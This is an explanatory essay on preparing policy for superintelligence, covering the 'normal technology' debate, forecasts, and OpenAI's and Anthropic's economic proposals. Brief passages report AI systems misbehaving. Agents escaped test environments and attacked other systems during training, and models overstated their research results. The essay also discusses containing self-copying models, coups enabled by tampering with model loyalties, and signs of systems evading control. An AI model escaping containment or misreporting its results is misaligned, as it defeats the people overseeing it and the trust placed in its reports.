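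Surveillance has always been limited by the staff it needs. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, one for every 180 people in the country, and many informers. AI removes most of that limit. Amodei wants to close a gap in American law that lets agencies buy personal data in bulk from private companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location records from the phone company, but agencies can buy similar data from brokers. The House of Representatives passed a bill against such purchases in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Amodei also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. This would help small businesses more than large ones, which can already pay for good lawyers. The government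 would still have an advantage because it can demand documents and make arrests.

The companies need checks as well. Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and in January 2026 he warned, as Axios reported, that AI companies could use their products to brainwash their customers. Besides regulation, he wants more separation of powers inside the companies, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission. Such a body may restrain a chief executive, but the public does not choose its members and cannot remove them. The measures in *AI-enabled coups* are easier for outsiders to verify. A company could require several people to approve any change to a model's loyalties, record who approved it, and let auditors inspect the record and the model. A regulator should choose and pay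 those auditors, because a company can stop hiring auditors who find problems.

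## 2025: The objection that superintelligence is the wrong thing to plan for

The plans for national projects, deterrence and safeguards against coups are all based on the possibility that superintelligence might arrive soon and change who holds power. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that governments should plan for a more familiar kind of technology. The essay became the best-known case against organising policy around superintelligence. Other critics object that the concept is too vague to guide policy, that it draws attention away from harm AI already causes, and that fear of it could lead democracies to damage themselves.

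### Why a breakthrough takes decades to matter

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet, and they expect it to matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution. But they think the change will take decades, because a discovery passes through several stages before it affects many people, and each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

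Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals then adopt the product and learn what it is good for, and eventually organisations, laws and professional norms adapt to it. Most tests of AI measure only the first stage. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from the exam, and a law firm still has to find out how often the model cites cases that don't exist.

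Electricity went through the same stages. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around small motors on each machine. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides on the essay, cited figures showing that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The resulting rise in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. By those figures, AI made each of those hours about a quarter more productive, a large gain over very few hours.

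Faster invention does little to shorten the slow stages that follow it. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test on patients. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 7.3, and even instant discovery would leave seven years of testing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use drug trials to criticise both those who ignore such bottlenecks and those who accept them. They would ask whether regulators can speed up the trials too.

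### Capability and permission

The essay also separates intelligence from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. A model that could run a bank well cannot move money until someone gives it access to the accounts. People can therefore control even a very capable system by giving it only the access it needs for a task, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange.

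Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person tends to start approving actions without checking them. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse bad requests. A model that writes a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the user wants it for marketing or for fraud, so the email provider has to catch the fraud.

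Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual description of superintelligence incoherent because AI should be compared with people who have AI, as in OpenAI's definition. They think few tasks resemble chess, where speed of calculation gives a machine an overwhelming advantage. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are useful because they are specific enough to test.

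### Resilience

If all this is right, governments have time, and they should spend it on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four groups of measures:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical skills and policy capacity that defenders need
- doing things that help whatever course AI takes
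- doing things that make sense only if AI stays under human control

The alternative is non-proliferation, which Narayanan and Kapoor think relies too much on a single barrier. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier would fail all at once, and nobody would be prepared for the consequences. Enforcing non-proliferation would also concentrate AI in a few companies and agencies, which they see as a danger to democracy in itself.

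They returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Their best example is computer security. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Attackers and defenders both used them, but defenders knew their own systems better, and software became safer without restrictions on the tools. To guard against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

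The record since then supports them only partly. By mid-November 2026 researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws rose to roughly 1,400, from fewer than 700 a year earlier. A review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that defence needs more money and people, but the human bottlenecks that slow AI's effect on the economy also slow the people who fix flaws.

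They acknowledge that resilience is politically difficult, because it requires legislators, agencies, hospitals, power companies and schools all to do their part, and the American government is not good at coordinating such work. Restricting a handful of AI companies is much simpler, which they think explains much of its appeal.

### Who can skip the slow stages

The argument about jobs is stronger than the argument about safety, because a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers does not have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two arguments separately, and the journalist Derek Thompson accepted only the one about jobs in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026).

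An AI company can also adopt AI quickly, by putting a new model to work on its own research the day training ends. So can a president who controls the army, by ordering it to use AI. Slow adoption by law firms and hospitals does not protect against a small group that uses AI to seize power.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 are a counterexample, because they attacked other systems during training. But the incident was partly a failure of ordinary computer security, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to improve anyway.

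The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* objects more generally that a gradual start would not mean AI's effects will continue to resemble those of earlier technologies. The essay nevertheless suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing an abnormal technology has even more reason not to slow its own defences.

Their position on recursive self-improvement has shifted. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it would not lead to superintelligence, because AI could not remove the outside bottlenecks by redesigning itself. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. By July 2026 this exception had become part of the thesis. In his conference lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the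 framework correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor and colleagues founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to measure how close AI is to recursive self-improvement. The shift is a sensible response to the evidence, but it makes the case for patience depend on the absence of a development that could happen inside a few companies.

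### Too vague to guide policy

An article in the online magazine Persuasion responds to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence by arguing that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than weight. It relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed in 1983 that people have several separate intelligences, such as musical and interpersonal intelligence. If nobody can measure intelligence, officials cannot tell when a machine's intelligence has exceeded that of humans.

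This goes too far as psychology, because researchers have known since 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But superintelligence is still hard to define in practice. Bostrom, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give conflicting definitions, and the drafters of the September 2026 bills had to deal with this problem.

The best reply is that a government can act on specific abilities without settling what superintelligence is. Food inspectors have no single measure of a safe restaurant, so they check the fridge temperature and look for rats. Similarly, officials can test whether a model can break into a network, copy itself to another computer or carry out AI research unaided. The Persuasion article largely agrees, since it calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems.

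Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the objection, that AI should be compared with people who use AI, needs a different answer. It assumes that people still add something. In chess they once did, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner. It also matters which people have the AI. If one company has a system far better than everyone else's, its staff and the system together are at least as intelligent as the system alone, but that will do little to reassure the public.

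### A distraction from present harms

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of catastrophe turns immediate questions about corporate accountability, lost jobs and biased algorithms into abstract puzzles, and that the people who warn loudest are the ones building the systems. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a similar complaint about the autumn of 2026, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a public panic over extinction. It argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists defer to insiders while treating critics such as the linguist Emily Bender as mere sceptics.

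In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether hearing about extinction makes people worry less about present harms, using survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. The experiments measured only what citizens think, though. A legislature's time is more limited than a citizen's capacity for worry, so a committee that holds one AI hearing a year could still neglect welfare algorithms by devoting that hearing to extinction.

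Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, go further, arguing that the two camps need each other. They model people who are already losing their livelihoods to AI, such as illustrators, and people who expect to lose out later. Each group can resist the common threat or fight the other group. If the second group doesn't help the first, the first loses, and the second has fewer allies when its turn comes. AI companies therefore gain when the two groups fight each other. They assume that both groups want much the same thing, which is often true of liability rules and outside audits. It is less true of a ban on training larger models, which would do little for an illustrator whose work today's models can already replace.

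A financial interest also doesn't make a warning false. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio works mainly in universities. Anyone who suspects that AI companies exaggerate for commercial reasons, including regulatory capture, has good reason to want outsiders to test the models.

A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that the normal-technology view's case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. A legislator can therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about superintelligence and still regulate many of AI's present harms.

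### Fear and emergency powers

An article in the magazine New Humanist warns that democracies that fear extinction may suspend freedoms and regret it later. It argues that new AI laws should be carefully written, publicly debated, open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. The EU's AI Act does fairly well by this standard because elected bodies voted for it and it provides rights of complaint, but it has no expiry date that would force legislators to reconsider it.

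Narayanan and Kapoor judge how extraordinary a measure is by whether it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, whether it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification should be. All three would apply to an executive order forbidding the publication of model weights, but hardly any would apply to an act of Congress requiring companies to report serious accidents.

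Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the American government feared that criminals would use strong encryption to hide their messages. It restricted exports of the technology, proposed a back door into private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The courts and the executive later undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a similar overreaction to AI, and they see an early sign of it in the Trump administration's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

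The designation can also support the opposite conclusion, since the administration did not need a superintelligence emergency to impose it. Governments tend to grab emergency powers when something surprises them and they have no plan. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and the government later used one of its sections to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. But Congress had given that section an expiry date, and it lapsed in March 2020 after several renewals. The danger of panic is therefore a reason to write limits, expiry dates and rights of appeal into law beforehand. This reply is a much weaker defence of measures that would themselves need permanent surveillance, such as a worldwide ban on powerful chips in private hands.

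### The record to December 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics until AI helped prove it in November 2026. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That is more than were solved between 1992 and 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four. Only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

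AI has also improved at unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3, players must work out the rules of a small game without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard version. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

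AI did worse at inventing ways to improve AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, although they had already seen the human method. In a study Kirgis and colleagues published in July, AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had first worked on those questions rejected both of the resulting papers.

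The wider economy has changed slowly too. In May 2026, as Thompson pointed out, growth was still average and American unemployment was still below 5%, but young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI were already doing worse.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A mathematical proof needs no factory, patient or licence, and a computer can check it, so mathematics shows how fast AI can advance when almost nothing outside the research slows it down. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, which is about AI's effects on society. That is logically fair, but it means that even a long run of breakthroughs would not count against their view until the effects arrived, and by then a government might have little time to prepare.

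AI research, the field that matters most, lies somewhere between mathematics and medicine, because a computer can score many experiments automatically but somebody has to choose which ones are worth the scarce chips they use. The Epoch AI result suggests that AI was still poor at choosing experiments in October 2026. However, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by the evaluator METR, calculated that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting OpenAI's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. People and AI are evidently making faster progress together, even if AI cannot yet do the inventive part alone.

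### What the forecasters were asked

The best-known AI forecasts from 2026 answer different questions, so they don't settle how urgently a government should act. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June (superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests). Anthropic surveyed its own staff and the American public for *The AI expectations gap*, which it published in October. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind, and two weeks later the researcher Ege Erdil gave estimates in a debate that Patel published.

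| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April and May 2026 | When AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April and May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
| Anthropic staff who responded | August 2026 | Whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
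| US adults | August 2026 | The same | 39% expect it |
| Patel | November 13, 2026 | When AI will match the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | November 13, 2026 | When AI will match the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 27, 2026 | The chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% |
| Erdil | November 27, 2026 | When full automation will arrive | Median 2040 |

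Averaging these would be meaningless because some are dates, one is a probability, and others are shares of people. Making a single great discovery is also far less demanding than beating professionals in every office job, so someone could expect the first by 2030 and the second in 2050 without contradiction.

Even the two Anthropic figures are a poor measure of how likely people think the discovery is. Suppose "expect" means thinking it more likely than not. If 91% of staff expect it, their average probability could be anywhere from about 46% (if those people are barely convinced and the rest think it impossible) to about 96%. For the public's 39%, the range is about 20% to 70%. The ranges overlap, so the two groups could have the same average probability, though this is unlikely.

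The panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century. If an expert sees an 80% chance of that, and gives 2050 as the median date if it happens, then the chance of reaching it by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The panel also answered before most of the year's results in mathematics, which Patel gave as a major reason for changing his mind, so it would be interesting to ask the same experts again.

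Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are even weaker. In a July 2024 essay listed in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a rate, as insurers do with house fires, and no accepted theory from which to derive one. In a 2023 survey cited by New Humanist, AI experts gave a median estimate of a 5% chance that superintelligence, if achieved, would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. There is no track record by which to judge whose forecasts are more accurate.

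### Deciding without a date

A government has to decide whether to prepare while experts still disagree. Suppose that preparing costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10. Preparing is then worthwhile on average if the chance of that loss without preparation exceeds 10%. This is the chance of the harm, not of superintelligence itself. An official who sees a 20% chance of superintelligence, and thinks half of those cases would go badly without preparation, puts the chance of harm at 10%, exactly at the threshold.

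Preparing can also do damage if the danger never comes. A licensing system may keep useful products off the market, or an agency may hold on to powers that it no longer needs. If F is the cost of such a false alarm, which occurs with probability 1 − p, preparation pays when

10p > 1 + (1 − p)F

and therefore when

p > (1 + F) / (10 + F)

The examples below are only illustrations, and they assume that every policy costs 1 and would prevent the same loss.

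| Cost of a false alarm | Possible example | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (the policy pays for itself anyway) | Fixing security holes in hospitals | 0% |
| 0 | Testing models for dangerous abilities | 10% |
| 2 | Requiring a licence before release | 3/12, or 25% |
| 5 | Banning the training of more capable models | 6/15, or 40% |

The size of the loss can matter more than any of this. If a ban would prevent a loss of 1,000, the threshold in the last row falls from 40% to 6/1,005, or about 0.6%. This is why people who fear extinction support drastic measures even if they think extinction is unlikely. It also explains much of Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of the numbers, since a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any policy based on a probability nobody can check.

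Better measurement would help both sides. Suppose a government prepares the costliest restriction in the table but imposes it only if tests show the danger is close. If the tests catch 80% of real dangers and give a false alarm in 10% of the other cases, preparation is worthwhile when 8p is greater than 1 + 0.5(1 − p). The threshold for p is then about 18% instead of 40%. If the tests catch only 40% of real dangers, the threshold rises to 33%. Narayanan and Kapoor call for reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, and a person who expects superintelligence by 2030 should want that at least as much.

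Waiting for a warning works only if the government can respond in time. If recruiting and training inspectors takes two years and the warning comes six months ahead, the government has to start before it knows whether it will need them. It should therefore begin with preparations that are cheap but take a long time.

Several policies make sense on either view. Testing shows both whether a product works and whether it is dangerous. Incident reports, which aviation regulators have used for decades, reveal ordinary faults as well as early signs that a system is evading control. Better security protects hospitals from criminals and model weights from spies. Frequent, detailed labour data would show whether AI is replacing workers, and a finance ministry needs that information whether the change takes three years or thirty. In *AI*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Upadhyaya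 (2026) likewise argues that today's AI agents justify early governance even if AGI comes late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, and that governments should prepare for many challenges besides alignment. Both camps support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted in May 2026 that the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of them.

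Other policies depend on the forecast. If superintelligence is decades away, a national project to build it wastes enormous sums, and a ban on training gives up medicines and growth for no benefit. The two sides disagree most about releasing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think that making powerful AI widely available often makes society more resilient, because defenders get it and no company can monopolise it. Someone who expects a model to become dangerous within a year or two would worry that no later government could undo its release. A legislature could postpone each release for a few months while defenders use the model to fix their systems, but it would then have to decide whether to allow the release.

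## April 2026: Industrial policy for superintelligence

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence. Industrial policy means using public money, taxes, ownership and rules to shape what an economy produces and who gains from it. Governments have used it to build up their steel, car and computer chip industries. OpenAI wanted to use it for an economy in which machines do much of the work, and compared the task to the New Deal, the 1930s American reforms that created Social Security. Anthropic followed in June with a narrower but more detailed plan for jobs and incomes.

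### What OpenAI proposed

The public wealth fund attracted more attention than any other proposal. It would hold shares in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to every citizen. The richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, so a rising stock market does little for most people. OpenAI did not say where the money would come from, but Altman has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size should hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year.

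OpenAI also wanted governments to rely less on taxing wages and more on taxing capital. Payroll taxes pay for most of Social Security, and they raise less when a company replaces employees with software. OpenAI listed higher taxes on large capital gains and corporate income, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", and taxes on automated labour (quoted in CFO Dive). This would reverse decades of American policy. The top rate is 20% on capital gains but 37% on wages, and Congress cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21% in 2017 (Axios, *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario*, 2026).

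OpenAI named no rates, and some of these taxes would be hard to collect. A capital gains tax brings in nothing until the owner sells, so a founder who borrows against shares can put off paying for decades. Altman's levy, payable in shares, would avoid that problem. A tax on automated labour needs a definition of automation, which is hard to write because spreadsheets do work that clerks once did, yet hardly anyone wants to tax them.

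The safety net would expand automatically. Legislators would choose measures of disruption in advance, such as the unemployment rate or job losses in a region, and set a threshold for each. Once a measure passed its threshold, people would get larger unemployment benefits, quick cash payments and training vouchers, and this help would shrink as conditions improved. Congress has often passed emergency laws in downturns, but it would not have to do so each time.

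OpenAI suggested that employers and unions try a 32-hour week at full pay while maintaining output and service. According to the text NDTV quotes, if the trial worked, workers would keep the shorter week or get the saved hours as paid leave. Doing 40 hours' work in 32 hours requires 25% more output per hour. Narayanan's slides include figures showing that AI had raised productivity across the economy by less than one percentage point, so few employers could do this yet, though some software teams might.

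OpenAI compared access to AI with literacy and electricity, and wanted everyone to have at least a free or cheap version. This would help people who can't afford a subscription, but it would also make the government a large customer of companies like OpenAI. Data centres would pay for their own electricity so households would not subsidise them. Private companies would share the risk of new power lines with the state, on terms that protected taxpayers from commercial losses. Universities, hospitals and community colleges would get laboratories where AI helps run experiments.

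The second half of the paper is about safety. OpenAI wanted "model-containment playbooks" for cases where a dangerous model's weights are already public or a model has started copying itself. These would be coordinated plans like those that health agencies have for an outbreak. Since nobody can recall public weights, cloud companies could, for instance, cut off customers who ran the model while software makers fixed the flaws it exploited. According to The Decoder, companies would also report near misses, such as a model with unexpected abilities that had not yet harmed anyone. Many of these ideas need a lot more work. OpenAI called them exploratory and offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. It had received more than 400 responses by June 9.

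### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) matches policies to the American unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping workers, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, aid to hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
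| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, and perhaps a universal basic income or a wealth fund |

Wage insurance helps people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. If a worker's pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 and the insurance covers half the difference, the worker gets $7,500 a year for a limited time. An American study found that the insurance got people back to work quickly enough to pay for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance also works only if workers can find another job.

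The retention credits would go to companies that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles. Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive firms, and a company could also claim them for workers it meant to keep anyway. A cheaper first step might be to stop giving machines better tax treatment than worker training. An earlier Anthropic survey of policy ideas cites Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, who points out that an American company can deduct the whole cost of an AI system at once but can give an employee only $5,250 of tax-free education.

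Capital accounts are investment accounts that the government opens for individuals. The United States already puts $1,000 into one for each child born from 2025 to 2028. These accounts can hold only index funds. Anthropic would let them hold shares in AI companies and would extend them to adults, starting with young workers and people in exposed occupations. At 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 in 18 years. Anthropic accepts that this is too slow for anyone who loses a job soon, but argues that the accounts have to start early to be worth anything later.

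At the highest level, benefits would gradually move towards a common floor, so people who had earned $150,000 and $40,000 would eventually receive the same amount. Anthropic does not yet recommend particular taxes for this level, but its candidates include taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use. It also warns that some early measures could do harm later because they tie income to having a job.

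Anthropic goes further than OpenAI on how fast companies may replace workers. It would support rules to control that pace if disruption reaches the middle level and exceeds the economy's ability to adapt. The rules would have to cover every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its competitors. Anthropic also promised $200 million in connection with its proposals, but Fortune (2026) found few details of the commitment.

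### How fast jobs go and how fast people adjust

Both companies worry about social stability. They argue mainly that the harm depends on how fast jobs vanish relative to how fast people find other work and how fast taxes and benefits adjust. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000. That fall was bearable partly because it took a century, so many farmers worked until they retired while their children chose other jobs. The same change in ten years would have ruined millions of families.

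Let s be the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and f the share of unemployed people who find a job. Unemployment is steady when the two flows are equal, s(1 − u) = fu, which gives

u = s / (s + f)

In a normal year s is roughly 1.3% in the United States and f roughly 25%, so unemployment settles at 4.9%. If AI doubles the rate at which people lose jobs, unemployment rises to 9.4%. If finding a job also takes twice as long, it rises to 17%, and if it takes four times as long, to 29%, above the peak of about 25% in 1933. Fairly modest changes in both rates would therefore take unemployment through all three of Anthropic's levels.

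Benefits become less adequate at the same time. Most states pay them for 26 weeks. When 25% of unemployed people find work each month, 18% of those who lose a job are still looking after six months. When only 12.5% find work each month, 45% are still looking, so more than twice as many people would run out of benefits under the same rules.

Taxes have a similar problem. Suppose workers receive 60% of national income and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40% and pay 15%. The government collects 18 + 6 = 24% of national income. If the workers' share falls to 30%, it collects 9 + 10.5 = 19.5%, and the economy has to grow by 23% for the government to collect as much as before. Amodei expects fast growth to create a tax base that can pay for everyone, but this can happen only if legislatures tax the income that is growing.

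### When wages rise, stall or fall

Even if people have time to adjust, their new jobs may pay badly. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy made up of many tasks, a growing share of which machines can do. The tasks depend on one another, so those that only people can do become bottlenecks and pay well. Automation lowers wages by taking tasks away from people, while investment in more machines raises wages by making the remaining human tasks more valuable.

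A simple version shows how this works. Let b be the share of tasks that machines can do and K the amount of machinery, where K = 1 can do as much as the whole workforce in those tasks. If tasks are fairly hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of one half), output Y and the wage w are

Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1 − b)²)

w = (1 − b)² × Y²

If there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do, people keep doing some of those tasks, and the formulas become Y = K + 1 and w = 1. The figures below are illustrative.

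| Situation | Tasks machines can do | Machinery | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 2 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 67% |
| Automation without new investment | 75% | 2 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Automation with some investment | 75% | 4.5 | 5.33 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Automation with heavy investment | 75% | 9 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Full automation | 100% | 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |

In the third row, output doubles and wages don't change. In the fourth, workers benefit greatly from automation. But once machines can do everything, people earn only what a machine would cost for the same work, and further investment doesn't help them. Korinek and Suh also found that faster productivity growth could raise wages along with profits, while shortages of a resource such as land could push wages down further.

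Superintelligence would be close to the last row for office work, though some people will still want a human priest or nurse. Training grants and wage insurance suit the rows above it, but in the last row people need an income that doesn't come from work. The model assumes everyone finds a job at the going wage, so it leaves out unemployment, and it can't predict which row comes next. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. If he is right, most of this analysis would have little practical relevance.

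### Have the jobs started to disappear?

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from companies not hiring people, rather than laying them off, and the report lists AI as a possible cause.

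The size of the gap depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment was on trend in April 2023, 700,000 of the missing jobs existed then and have since been lost, and the other 800,000 are expected growth that never happened. If expected growth were half as large, the gap would be 1.1 million.

The decline has several possible explanations other than AI. Many companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. The Federal Reserve then raised interest rates from near zero to above 5%, and for several years a tax rule made it more expensive to employ software developers. Some jobs also moved abroad. The decline began one month after the release of GPT-4, too early for AI to have started it, although AI may account for more of it since then.

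A better test compares people within the same firm. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. They used payroll records covering millions of American workers and allowed for anything that affected a whole firm at once, such as higher interest rates. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. This is good evidence that beginners in these occupations are faring worse, but AI may not be the cause, because a firm that wants to save money may stop hiring junior programmers first for unrelated reasons.

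Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic economist Peter McCrory had reviewed 18 months of the company's research and seen no significant effect on the United States so far. This is less at odds with the other evidence than it seems, because even if all 1.5 million missing workers were unemployed, they would add only about 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

In October 2026 the data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment worldwide had fallen 5.3% since its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Revelio Labs relies heavily on online profiles and job advertisements,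 which may miss some workers in poorer countries. The Philippine industry association says that the country's call centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. The global decline and the Philippine growth could both be real if companies moved calls from richer countries to the Philippines while employing fewer people overall.

These results are a problem for both companies' plans. Unemployment benefits, wage insurance and retention credits help people who have had a job, but much of the damage so far seems to affect people who have never had one. A graduate who gives up looking doesn't count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate may not rise enough to trigger help. Anthropic would support young people who cannot find a first job, but only once unemployment reaches about 10%. A separate trigger based on the employment rate of people in their early twenties would detect the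 problem sooner.

### What a wealth fund could pay

A $1 trillion fund that pays out 4% a year would distribute $40 billion, or about $118 for each of 340 million Americans. Paying each person $10,000 a year would take $3.4 trillion annually, which would require about $85 trillion in assets. That is about 40 times the size of Norway's fund, the largest in the world, which The Fulcrum puts at $2.1 trillion.

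| Fund | Assets | Payout rate | Per American per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at its spring 2026 valuation | $42.6 billion | 4% | $5 |
| A trillion-dollar fund | $1 trillion | 4% | $118 |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal | $7 trillion | 5% | $1,029 |
| A fund that pays $10,000 each | $85 trillion | 4% | $10,000 |

The first row is what Altman offered the Trump administration as a gift, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Sam Altman’ın Washington hamlesi*, which cites the Financial Times. He also wanted other AI companies to contribute. The third row comes from a bill that would give the public half of the big AI companies. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* gives the same estimate of slightly more than $1,000 per person.

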